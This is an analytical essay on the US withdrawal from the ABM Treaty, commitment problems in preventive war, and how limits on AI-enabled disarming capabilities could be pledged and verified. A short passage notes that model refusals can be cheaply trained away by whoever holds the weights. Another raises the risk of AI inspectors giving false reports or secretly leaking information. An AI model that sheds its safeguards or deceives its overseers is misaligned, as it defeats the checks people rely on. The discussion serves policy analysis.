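The National Missile Defense Act, which passed the Senate 97 to 3, made it American policy to deploy a defense against limited missile attacks "as soon as is technologically possible". Clinton signed it in July 1999. He then tried to amend the ABM Treaty to allow a defense based in Alaska, but Russia refused. In September 2000, after two of the first three interception tests had failed, he left the decision on deployment to his successor.

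### The notice of December 2001

The Bush administration had wanted to leave the treaty since taking office in January 2001, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day the Earth Didn't Stand Still*. In October 2001 Rumsfeld, who was again secretary of defense, postponed tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked a long-range missile target, because the treaty prohibited them. The postponement gave the administration a concrete example of how the treaty was holding back its program.

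On December 13, 2001, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty in six months. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his speech and the formal notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Bush said that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and neither did the hostility that had led each country to threaten the other with destruction. He argued that after the attacks of September 11, the greatest threats came from terrorists and "rogue states", and that the treaty hindered work on defenses against their missiles. In the notes, the United States cited the development of long-range missiles by several unnamed states as the "extraordinary events" the treaty required for withdrawal. American officials usually had North Korea and Iran in mind.

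Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, said on the Senate floor that technologies the treaty prohibited were still "mere concepts that are years away", the Arms Control Association reported. Withdrawal would therefore not protect anyone soon. Reed also thought terrorists were more likely to use ships or aircraft than long-range missiles. Senator Joseph Biden, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had warned the day before the September 11 attacks that abandoning the treaty could start a new arms race.

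Reed's point about terrorists was sound, since the September 11 hijackers had needed no missiles and no terrorist group was close to building an intercontinental one. His point about timing was less decisive. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) says that the treaty allowed tests of fixed land-based defenses but seriously constrained the administration's plans to use other missiles and radars against long-range missiles. An administration that wanted to use them eventually had to change the treaty or leave it.

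Bush's argument about Russia had a different weakness, because it relied on a promise that later presidents might not keep. He promised that withdrawal would not harm Russian security, and his administration designed its defenses to stop missiles from smaller states. President Trump's Golden Dome departs from that promise because it is also meant to stop Russian missiles.

### Whether Congress could have stopped the withdrawal

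The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't specify who can end one. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2 in 1972. Bush withdrew from it without asking Congress for approval.

On June 6, 2002, Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a resolution in the House calling on Bush to seek its approval for the withdrawal. The Speaker ruled the resolution out of order, and the House voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal of the ruling. Senator Russ Feingold tried and failed to open a debate in the Senate, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. Kucinich and other House members sued Bush on June 11, two days before the withdrawal took effect. They argued that a treaty is part of the "supreme law of the land", so a president cannot end one alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone.

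Judge John Bates dismissed the suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, on December 30, 2002, for two reasons. First, the 32 members of Congress who sued lacked *standing*, which requires a personal injury, because the withdrawal affected every member in the same way. Second, treaty termination was a "political question" for the elected branches. He did not rule on whether the withdrawal was constitutional. The Arms Control Association reported that the plaintiffs decided in January 2003 not to appeal.

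Bates relied on *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), a challenge to President Carter's termination of the defense treaty with Taiwan. The trial judge held that Carter needed Congress's consent, and an appeals court held that he did not. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without agreeing on a reason. One justice thought it premature because neither house had formally opposed the president. No final ruling has decided who has the power to end a treaty, so a president can withdraw from one unless Congress acts as a body.

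Congress had shown in 1987 that it could hold a president to the treaty by refusing to pay for forbidden tests. It had the same power in 2002 but didn't use it, because most members wanted a missile defense or did not object strongly enough. A rival deciding whether to trust an American limit would need to know how much support the limit had in Congress as well as what the treaty said.

### Russia's response

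Putin called the U.S. withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defenses (*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001). Bush's press secretary welcomed this assessment (White House, *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, 2001).

In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. Bush had announced the same range the month before he gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, so the withdrawal did not cause these cuts, but it did not prevent them either. The new treaty was weaker than earlier ones because it had no verification rules of its own and its limit applied only on the day it was due to expire.

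On June 14, 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The timing and Russia's earlier warnings make clear that it was responding to the withdrawal. But START II was already stalled, and Russia would have struggled to afford enough single-warhead missiles to replace those the treaty required it to give up. The withdrawal ended whatever chance remained of the ban taking effect, and Russia later deployed new missiles with multiple warheads.

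Moscow reacted more strongly once the United States proposed specific deployments. In 2007 Bush planned to put ten long-range interceptors in Poland, which Article IX of the ABM Treaty would have prohibited. They could have stopped very few Russian missiles, but Putin treated the plan as the start of something larger.

In March 2018 Putin announced several new weapons and presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. They included the Sarmat missile, the nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the underwater drone discussed earlier. He also described Avangard, a glider that separates from a missile at high speed and can maneuver on its way to a target, and Kinzhal, an air-launched missile.

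His account is only partly convincing, because the withdrawal cannot be the origin of all these weapons. Avangard grew out of Soviet work in the 1980s, when Moscow was concerned about SDI, and Russia tested a glider as early as 2004, too soon for a program begun after the withdrawal. Sarmat replaces an aging Soviet missile made in Ukraine, so Russia would have needed a similar missile anyway. Kinzhal is better suited to a regional war than to defeating American missile defenses. The cruise missile and the underwater drone fit his explanation better, because both avoid the paths that American interceptors cover. The withdrawal probably helped all these projects win money and political support.

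Putin also had good reason to play down the danger in 2001, when he could not stop the withdrawal and wanted better relations with Washington. In 2018 he was two weeks from an election and had reason to play it up.

The United States and Russia did not return to competing over the number of weapons. By February 2018, a month before Putin's speech, both had met the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in the 2010 New START treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the ABM Treaty had itself encouraged a larger Soviet arsenal, by sparing Moscow an expensive competition in defenses and freeing money for missiles. It quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed the Soviet Union more offensive weapons than it would otherwise have had. His testimony is evidence against the claim that the treaty restrained offensive forces, but it doesn't show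 that the Soviet Union would have built fewer missiles if it had faced growing American missile defenses.

### The American defense and China's expansion

The United States put its first new interceptors in Alaska in 2004. It still has only 44 long-range interceptors there and in California, fewer than half of the 100 the treaty allowed at a single site. But the treaty would not have allowed those locations or a defense of the whole country. It also banned sea-based defenses against long-range missiles, which the United States has since tested. The withdrawal therefore gave the country more freedom in where it placed its defenses and how it tested them than in how many interceptors it owned.

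China was never a party to the treaty but benefited from it. In 2001 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, so even a small American missile defense system could have stopped much of what survived an American first strike. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Chinese officials have cited American missile defenses as a reason to improve their forces.

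The timing makes it hard to blame the withdrawal for most of China's missile buildup. China had begun developing mobile long-range missiles in the 1980s, and its new silo fields appeared in 2021, nearly two decades after the treaty ended. In between, China became much richer, the United States improved its counterforce weapons, and relations worsened. Opponents of the withdrawal were right that China would build more missiles, but nobody can say how many it would have built if the treaty had survived, especially since the treaty did not protect Chinese missiles in their silos.

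### Obsolete or unaffordable to break

The argument that new threats ended the treaty has support. All but three senators, including many who wanted to keep the treaty, voted for a defense against limited attacks. Clinton tried to have both the defense and the treaty, but Russia refused to amend the treaty, so his successor had to choose between them.

Some Americans wanted to leave the treaty long before they worried about North Korea. In 1987, Weinberger was pressing Reagan to deploy defenses against the Soviet Union. In the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, a speaker recalls that a Heritage study group recommended overturning the treaty in 1995, three years before the Rumsfeld Commission reported. North Korea's missiles gave these opponents a better argument, which persuaded people who had not accepted their earlier ones.

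Leaving the treaty had also become less risky for the United States. In the 1980s the Soviet Union could have responded by adding thousands of warheads or walking out of arms talks that Reagan wanted to succeed, and his NATO allies would have blamed him. By 2001 the American economy was about 35 times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates. Russia was struggling to maintain the missiles it had, and Putin had little to gain from a confrontation. Bush was willing to reduce the American arsenal while removing the limit on defenses, which suggests he did not expect Russia to build more missiles in response.

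Russia's weakness alone does not explain the treaty's end, since Russia had been just as weak for most of the 1990s and Clinton kept the treaty throughout his presidency. He still wanted Russia to carry out START II and thought that leaving the ABM Treaty might prevent it. Bush already disliked the treaty, and he withdrew when Congress took the missile threat seriously and he did not fear Russia's response. He would have found it harder to justify leaving without the missile threat, and a stronger Russia would have given him more reason to accept an amendment or keep negotiating.

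A state with a large AI lead could reach the same point without any change in its rival. If it could build interceptors or satellites faster than the rival could build missiles, the rival's threat to respond would no longer deter it, even while the rival's arsenal grew. But the leading state might misjudge the risk, as the United States may have done. It judged the risk of withdrawing from the treaty by what Russia and China could do in 2001, but the weapons that critics now blame on the withdrawal appeared 15 to 20 years later.

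## Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A leading state would have to promise restraint while its rival could still retaliate, and keep that promise once the rival no longer could. The United States left the ABM Treaty when Russia could do little about it, and a state able to disarm its rival would have even less to fear from breaking a promise. The rival can foresee this, so it may not believe the promise even if the leaders who make it are sincere.

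### Promises made before a shift in power

James Fearon, whose doubts about AI-enabled disarming strikes came up earlier, described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two states should always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer the deal, but one will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can make it comply.

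Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing anyone who cheats. The gunslingers can't do this, because the one who was betrayed would be dead. A secure second strike lets a nuclear state punish even the worst betrayal, and a disarming capability would take that power away.

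The problem also arises when one state is growing stronger. Once it is strong, it can demand any terms that its rival would still prefer to war, and those terms will be worse for the rival than today's. It can make concessions now, but it can't guarantee that they will last. If even the most generous concessions now would not make up for the worse terms later, the rival does better by fighting while it still has a good chance of winning. The prospect of a bad peace is reason enough to fight, even if the rival expects no attack and judges the other state's motives correctly, because a state with no wish for conquest would still use its new strength to bargain harder.

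Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for this kind of war. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the rival prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the rival fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make the rival fight. As in the earlier calculation of the rival's choice, a nuclear war would be too destructive to be worth starting, but a cyberattack could be worthwhile.

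Fearon's main historical example is Russia before 1914. German leaders feared its growing army, and Russian leaders might have liked to promise never to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. Nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was not worth making. Fearon claims only that this may have made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War.

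In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. If a leading state promised restraint in exchange for cuts to a rival's nuclear arsenal, the rival would face a similar choice, because the cuts would make it safer for the leading state to break its promise.

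### A pledge with a penalty

In Fearon's account of preventive war, the rival knows the other state's motives. Patell and Guest drop this assumption in the appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint*. In their model, the leading state is either restrained, meaning that it gains nothing by threatening its rival's survival, or aggressive, meaning that it gains an amount V_D by doing so. Only the leading state knows which kind it is.

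The leading state first sends a signal, such as a public pledge with a penalty of m for breaking it. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

| Outcome | Leading state's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival starts a preventive war | −c | −c |
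| No war, and the leading state exploits its advantage | V_D − m if aggressive, −m if restrained | −V_B |
| No war, and the leading state refrains | 0 | 0 |

Here c is each side's loss from a war, and V_B is the rival's loss if the leading state exploits its advantage. The model assumes V_B is larger than c, so the rival would rather fight than accept that loss.

Take invented values of V_D = 100 and m = 30. If the pledge prevents a war, an aggressive state can break it later and still gain 70. The rival can foresee this, so the pledge should not reassure it. An aggressive state has no reason to break its word only if

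m ≥ V_D

With a penalty of 120, for example, an aggressive state would end up 20 worse off by exploiting its advantage than by keeping the pledge. The rival then doesn't need to know which kind of state it faces, because both kinds would refrain. A large enough penalty changes what an aggressive state will do without revealing the state's intentions.

Patell and Guest describe one case in which a pledge does reveal whether a leader is aggressive. An aggressive leader may believe that leaving its advantage unused would be worse than a war now, perhaps because the rival would catch up and threaten it in turn. If each side would lose 20 in a war, a penalty of more than 120 for breaking the pledge would lead such a leader to refuse it and accept the war. The rival would learn that the leader is aggressive, but the two states would fight the war that the pledge was meant to prevent.

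### Which costs make a signal believable

The political scientist Kai Quek distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when a state pays the cost and whether its later actions change the amount. Patell and Guest include all four in their game. The table shows what an aggressive state receives when V_D is 100 and the signal costs 30, assuming the rival does not attack.

| Signal | When the state pays | If it exploits | If it refrains | Gain from exploiting |
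|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | 70 | −30 | 100 |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | 70 | −30 | 100 |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A sunk or installment cost leaves the temptation at 100, because the state pays the same amount whether it keeps its word or not.

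In many disputes a sunk cost still works as a signal. A state that mobilizes its army, for instance, shows that it cares enough about the dispute to run a risk that a less determined state would avoid. In Patell and Guest's game, however, an aggressive state is willing to give up more than a restrained one. If war would lower the leading state's payoff by 20, a restrained state would give up as much as 20 to prevent it. An aggressive state would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 from exploiting its advantage later. It would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained state would make, so making one doesn't prove restraint.

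Scrapping a nearly finished submarine-tracking system would waste the money already spent on it, but would also reduce what the leading state could gain by attacking, at least until it built another.

Tying hands works only if someone would punish the government for breaking its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that the prospect of public disapproval can make assurances believable. But a survey can't show how voters would judge a government that had just won permanent dominance.

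Some penalty would probably remain, since a country that ruled by force would lose the goodwill it could have enjoyed by simply growing richer than everyone else. Patell and Guest don't think this penalty is enough to make a pledge credible. They are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as a deposit that the leading state would forfeit by breaking its promise, because these don't depend on public opinion. The deposit would have to be worth at least as much to the leading state as exploiting its advantage.

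### When the rival is unsure

The rival's choice changes if it doubts that the leading state will ever be able to exploit an advantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that war would cost the rival 20 and exploitation would cost it 100. If P is the chance of exploitation, waiting costs the rival 100P on average, while fighting costs 20. It should hold back as long as

P < 20/100 = 20%

If the rival sees a 30% chance that the capability will work and a 50% chance that the leading state is aggressive, P is 15% (30% × 50%). That is low enough to reassure the rival, so it waits even though the leading state has made no pledge.

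A weak pledge can help, but only when the rival is close to the threshold at which it would fight. Suppose the chance that the capability will work rises to 50%, so that P is 25% and the rival would fight. Suppose also that the rival doesn't know how much an aggressive leader would gain, and considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. A penalty of 30 would then deter three in ten aggressive leaders and reduce P to 17.5%. The same penalty had no effect when the rival was certain the gain would be 100. This supports Patell and Guest's view that partial reassurance may be enough.

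Because the game assumes that a preventive attack always stops the leading state, it sets the rival's threshold for attacking too low. The earlier calculation of when such an attack is worthwhile did not make this assumption.

### Changes in power and in leadership

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a pledge that is believable today might not stay believable. The first, which they call the *power shift* problem, is that the rival needs to know how the leading state will behave when it is far stronger, and the leading state's present conduct is weak evidence of that. The second is that the penalty for breaking the pledge may shrink relative to the leading state's economy. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3% of what the American economy produces in a year, but it would be about 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

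A promise to forgo a disarming capability is particularly hard to believe. Arms agreements between nuclear powers have rested partly on each side's ability to respond if the other cheats, so a rival's weapons give a state much of its reason to comply. A state that could destroy those weapons would have more to gain from breaking its promise and much less to lose.

Elections make the power shift harder to manage. A president who negotiates a pledge may leave office before the capability exists, and a successor who never made the promise would be the one tempted to break it. The successor may even have campaigned against the pledge. A president in a second term doesn't face the voters again, so their disapproval of a broken pledge is a smaller penalty.

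The second reason is that a restrained state may become an aggressive one (the *type shift* problem). Elections can cause this directly. If each new administration had a 10% chance of being aggressive, the chance of at least one aggressive one would be 19% after two elections and 27% after three. If the capability were certain to work, a rival with a 20% threshold would wait through two elections but not three.

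Policy can also change without an election. The Nixon administration gave its assurance about warhead accuracy in 1969 and abandoned it in 1974. Bush's assurance to Russia about missile defense lasted through several elections before Golden Dome departed from it. Powell points out a similar problem inside countries, since one Congress can't bind the next.

Power may change the people who hold it. No official has ever had a decisive strategic advantage, so a cautious rival may assume that anyone who acquired one would want to use it. Regular diplomacy can give the rival fresh evidence of what the current leaders want. But game theorists call private assurances "cheap talk", because aggressive leaders can offer them as easily as restrained ones.

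Elections can also help the rival, since voters may remove an aggressive leader before he or she acts. That gives the rival a reason to wait, but a new government could not undo a disarming strike by its predecessor.

### Where the game may mislead

In the game, the leading state's advantage is total, so exploiting it carries no risk of retaliation. Most of the evidence in earlier sections suggests that some risk would remain. Suppose exploitation would bring the leading state 100 but carry a 15% chance of nuclear retaliation, which would mean a loss of 500. The risk reduces its expected gain to 25, so a penalty of 30 for breaking its pledge is now enough to deter it, although neither the risk nor the penalty would be enough alone.

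The shift in power may also be slower than the game assumes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that highly capable AI will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give one state absolute dominance. Powell argues that bargaining breaks down because of shifts in power that are both large and rapid, so a gradual shift should leave more room for a deal. Mazarr still thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but he sees promises as a base for stronger measures.

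People who accept Fearon's theory still disagree about how large and fast the shift in power would be. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses his two explanations, especially the commitment problem, to argue that a race toward superintelligence carries a significant risk of war. Fearon himself doubts that AGI will provide a reliable disarming strike, and without one, the shift in power that the argument needs would not occur. His theory explains how a rational rival would respond to such a shift but doesn't predict whether it will happen.

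Secrecy also matters. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on states that gain power by investing in weapons. If a rival could see the whole investment before the weapons were ready, it could threaten to attack, and the investor would give up the project. War therefore requires some uncertainty about what the investor is doing. By this reasoning, a field of new interceptor silos is less likely to cause a surprise war than a secret program to track submarines. But the argument assumes that the weapons take time to build and that the state has chosen to build them. An ability to track submarines might instead emerge quickly from general progress in AI.

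The game may also make the problem look too easy, because Patell and Guest's restrained state gains nothing from its advantage. A real government could choose not to threaten its rival's survival and still use its new strength to get its way over Taiwan or trade. In Fearon's model, a declining state fights to avoid this kind of loss, so a believable pledge not to destroy China might not be enough to reassure Beijing.

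Forgoing specific capabilities addresses the commitment problem by keeping V_D small instead of making m large. A leading state that could not find its rival's submarines or stop their missiles would have little to gain from a first strike, whatever its intentions, and less power to coerce the rival over smaller matters. Patell and Guest treat this as a separate policy from restraint, but they acknowledge that the boundary between the two is partly a matter of definition, since a state might have very powerful AI and verifiably refrain from turning it into weapons.

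Fearon's theory supports this approach. He notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He sees this incentive in an old European practice in which a great power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and sometimes did.

The leading state could also break a promise not to build a capability, so the commitment problem remains. But it would gain nothing from cheating until the capability worked, and thousands of interceptors would take years to build. If it could instead train submarine-tracking software in a few weeks and run it on existing sensors, the promise would be hardly safer to rely on than a promise not to attack.

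### Whether institutions can bind a powerful state

The political scientist John Ikenberry is more optimistic that powerful states can restrain themselves. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what states did with the sudden dominance they gained by winning major wars. A winner can dominate the other states, abandon them to their disputes, or build a lasting order that they will accept. To build that order, it has to calm their fear that it will dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry calls this "strategic restraint" and says that leading states have increasingly practiced it since 1815 by joining institutions that limit how they can use their power.

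Ikenberry compares such institutions to a constitution. The party that wins an election can't use its victory to abolish the opposition, so the losers can accept defeat without risking everything. He writes that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions" (quoted in Roland's 2003 review of the book). In Patell and Guest's game, institutions would reduce V_D and raise m. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better than other states at restraining themselves this way, because institutions that link democracies are harder to abandon.

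Ikenberry's best example is the United States after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and new international financial institutions, and signed a security treaty with Japan, although it could have dominated its partners more directly. Most of these arrangements outlasted the Cold War, and in 2000 Ikenberry saw little sign that other states were forming a coalition against American power. He also argues that NATO and other Western institutions reassured Soviet leaders that the West would not exploit their weakness, which helped them accept a united Germany inside NATO.

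Ikenberry's argument directly conflicts with the power shift problem on one point. He thinks a wider gap in power makes binding institutions more likely, because weaker states want protection more and the leader has more to offer them. The leader accepts limits in the short term to secure an order that will serve it for longer. But a leader confident of a decisive strategic advantage would not need institutions to preserve its position, so Ikenberry's reasoning applies best to a leader that expects its rivals to catch up.

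Critics doubt that binding institutions restrain a dominant state much. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book as a first step but is skeptical that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit such a state's power. The National Interest's *Pushing Restraint* calls Ikenberry's statement about these institutions unobjectionable but questions whether it has much content. Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to tie other states down while leaving itself as free as possible.

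The Iraq War of 2003 was a hard test of Ikenberry's argument. The United States invaded without the explicit approval of the UN Security Council and over the objections of France and Germany, both democracies and NATO allies. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) revisits the argument in light of the war and the rise of China. The institutions survived the war, which is consistent with his claim that they last, but they could not stop a determined president from using force.

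Ikenberry's evidence also comes mainly from relations among democracies, most of them American allies, and China is neither a democracy nor an American ally. The Soviet Union's acceptance of German unification is closer to a case of two rivals, but Soviet leaders still had thousands of nuclear weapons and did not have to rely on Western institutions for their survival. The institutions of 1944 to 1951 also did not limit the number or accuracy of American nuclear weapons. The ABM Treaty, which the United States signed with a rival that was not a democracy, did limit a capability that could have threatened the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. But it held in the 1980s partly because Congress and the Soviet Union could both impose serious consequences for breaking it.

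## Defining and checking a limit on AI-enabled capabilities

In 1960 the American strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that a state close to a perfect surprise weapon might have reason to give it up, "if there is any possible way to do so", before a desperate enemy struck first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) quotes him in a survey of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. Whether this is possible depends on what exactly the state gives up. A rival must notice a violation to punish it, and must notice it in time to protect itself. Satellites can photograph interceptor silos, but they can't detect a program for picking out submarine noise that is stored on a disk.

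### What a limit could apply to

A limit could cover general AI systems, research that uses them, the resulting military software, sensors, interceptors, or how armed forces train and operate. The table's times for new satellites and interceptors are Pimpale's estimates. The other times are rough judgments that assume a large lead in AI.

| What the limit covers | What an outsider could observe | Time needed to break out | Ordinary uses lost |
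|---|---|---|---|
| General AI systems | Data centers, chip purchases and power use, but not what a model can do | None if a capable model already exists, otherwise months | Much of civilian and military AI |
| Research that uses AI | Very little without access to the computers | Weeks or months | Ocean science, radar and signal processing |
| Trained military software | Nothing | Minutes, if the owner kept a copy | Conventional surveillance and defense against attack submarines |
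| Sensors | Satellites and their orbits, but not always what they can detect | At least a year or two for new satellites, far less for new software on old ones | Mapping floods, watching ships, finding conventional forces |
| Interceptors | Flight tests, silos, rocket launches and objects in orbit | Three to five years | Defense against small arsenals |
| Exercises and deployments | Ships, aircraft and radio signals, but not quiet submarines | Hours to weeks | Training and protecting shipping |

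A limit on general AI systems would restrict all three disarming capabilities at once, but it would also require the leading state to give up the most. Patell and Guest consider guaranteeing that AI systems either cannot design such weapons or would refuse to. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Refusals are unreliable, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply undo the training behind them. A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor, or contribute to a discovery in radar or ocean science that engineers could turn into a weapon without further help from AI. Preventing such discoveries would mean keeping AI out of much useful research.

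A rule against using AI to study submarine detection would be narrower but no easier to check. Pimpale finds wake detection promising because progress depends mostly on signal processing and a better understanding of the ocean. Oceanographers work on many of the same problems, so an outsider could not tell from a project's subject whether it broke the rule.

Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements on creating cyberweapons infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. Software that recognizes missile trucks or submarines can also be hidden, so a promise to delete it offers little assurance. But this software is useless without fresh data, so a limit on sensors can restrict what a state could do with hidden copies.

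A limit on exercises could ban rehearsing the whole sequence, from tracking ballistic missile submarines to simulated strikes on them. This would leave an attacker less sure that its plan would work. But the attacker could resume rehearsals within days, and navies learn much of the same skill by practicing hunting attack submarines.

### Interceptors, missile trucks and submarines

Interceptors are the easiest of the three capabilities to limit, because a rival can watch silos being built and count objects in orbit. The superpowers watched for large radars in much the same way under the ABM Treaty. Other weapons in orbit might be easier to hide. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a space data center, and he recommends developing ways to inspect suspicious payloads.

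An inspection before launch might not have to reveal much. An interceptor in orbit needs a lot of fuel to reach a rising missile. If its engine's exhaust leaves at 3 kilometers a second and the interceptor has to gain 4 kilometers a second, the share of its mass that must be propellant is

1 − e^(−4/3) ≈ 74%

A communications satellite in low orbit needs far less. Inspectors could measure the fuel tanks without seeing the electronics.

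A cap on ground-based interceptors could leave the United States a defense against North Korea. The cap would have to cover kill vehicles as well as missiles, because one large interceptor might carry dozens of them. Satellites can't see inside a nose cone, so counting kill vehicles would require on-site inspectors.

Tracking missile trucks is harder to limit because the software for it can run on satellites that also have ordinary uses. Loading a new program changes nothing visible in orbit. A rival would therefore have to judge the satellites by what they could do, and might object even if their stated purpose was reasonable. China protested strongly when the United States deployed THAAD, a missile defense system, in South Korea to stop North Korean missiles. According to Pimpale, China feared that the system could help tell Chinese warheads from decoys.

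Submarine tracking is the hardest to limit, since it depends on secrecy and uses many of the same ships, aircraft and hydrophones that protect convoys. Underwater drones make it harder still because a navy can build them faster than submarines and with less attention from its rivals. Pimpale's idea of turning Starlink into a radar network shows how little an outsider might see. The satellites cover most of the world and can receive faint signals, but they can't send powerful radar pulses. The next generation could carry a hidden transmitter, or the existing satellites could pick up echoes of pulses sent from somewhere else. He thinks China could do the same with its planned Qianfan network.

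Lidar satellites are an exception. Pimpale says a large constellation of them would be useful mainly for finding submarines, so building one would reveal an intention to attack. Under a ban, the leading state would give up little besides the ability to find submarines, and a limit on laser power could still allow the much weaker instruments that scientists use to measure ice.

### Proof that gives the secret away

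Suppose the United States promised China that it could not track Chinese missile submarines. China could test the claim by asking American operators to mark the submarines' positions on a chart and comparing the marks with the true positions. Correct answers would expose the violation, but China would also learn from them which submarines were too noisy. Wrong answers would prove little, because the operators could fail on purpose. Even if they tried their best and failed 20 times in a row, their true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

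Chinese inspectors could instead examine the American sensors and software. They would then learn which sounds or wakes gave their submarines away, and China could fix those weaknesses or use the same method against American submarines. The United States would lose techniques it also needs against attack submarines. China would risk something too, since its inspectors' questions would reveal which signals it was worried about. Missile trucks raise the same problem, because a state can't show that it is unable to tell a real launcher from a decoy without revealing its satellite images and how its software sorts them.

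Openness that proves a state's compliance can also make that state less secure, a general problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of them work, notes that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets.

Pimpale proposes using AI systems as inspectors. An AI inspector could study secret files, report whether it found a violation, and then have its memory wiped. At first, human inspectors from the weaker state would have to assist it under the leader's close supervision. These measures would limit leaks, but even a bare report of a violation would reveal to the weaker state that some way of finding its submarines existed. The two states would also have to agree on who built the inspector. The weaker state would suspect that a system built by the leader would give false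 reports. The leader would fear that a system built by the weaker state could secretly send out information, and such a system might also be too weak to detect what better AI had concealed. Pimpale acknowledges that a growing lead would make violations easier to hide, so verification would have to improve along with AI.

### What AI verification can check

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for rules on civilian AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide it into two claims a state would have to prove: that its declared computing follows the rules, and that it has no undeclared computing that could break them. Patell and Guest apply the same two claims to a leading state, whose rivals would need to believe that the AI systems they know about can't or won't threaten their survival, and that no others exist.

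Both claims have to hold, because a cheater would choose the easier one to evade. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data center, a state that wanted to cheat would build the data center and probably get away with it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes some checks that need almost no cooperation from the other state, some that need its permission, and some that need special hardware. Baker and colleagues combine such checks into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

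The power sensors would support *compute accounting*. Inspectors would use a data center's chips and electricity use to estimate how much computing it could have done, then compare that total with the jobs the owner declared. They could also rerun parts of those jobs to check whether the results matched. If the declared work accounted for only 80% of the computing, inspectors would ask what the rest was for.

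Harack and colleagues propose that both states build and guard a neutral data center where a job can be checked without revealing it. When the inspected state ran a program, its equipment would produce a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code that fixes the program and its data without disclosing them. The state would later load the program into the neutral data center, where the other state could use the code to confirm that nobody had changed it. The other state could then run secret tests there, and only the results would leave the building. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) presents such tools as infrastructure for governing AI without exposing state or company secrets.

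In principle, such a center could ease the inspection dilemma. China could supply recordings of its own submarines as the secret test, and the United States could supply its sonar software. Neither would see what the other had brought. But China would be placing some of its most sensitive recordings in a building that American engineers had helped build. The United States could also submit its second-best program and keep its best on an undeclared computer.

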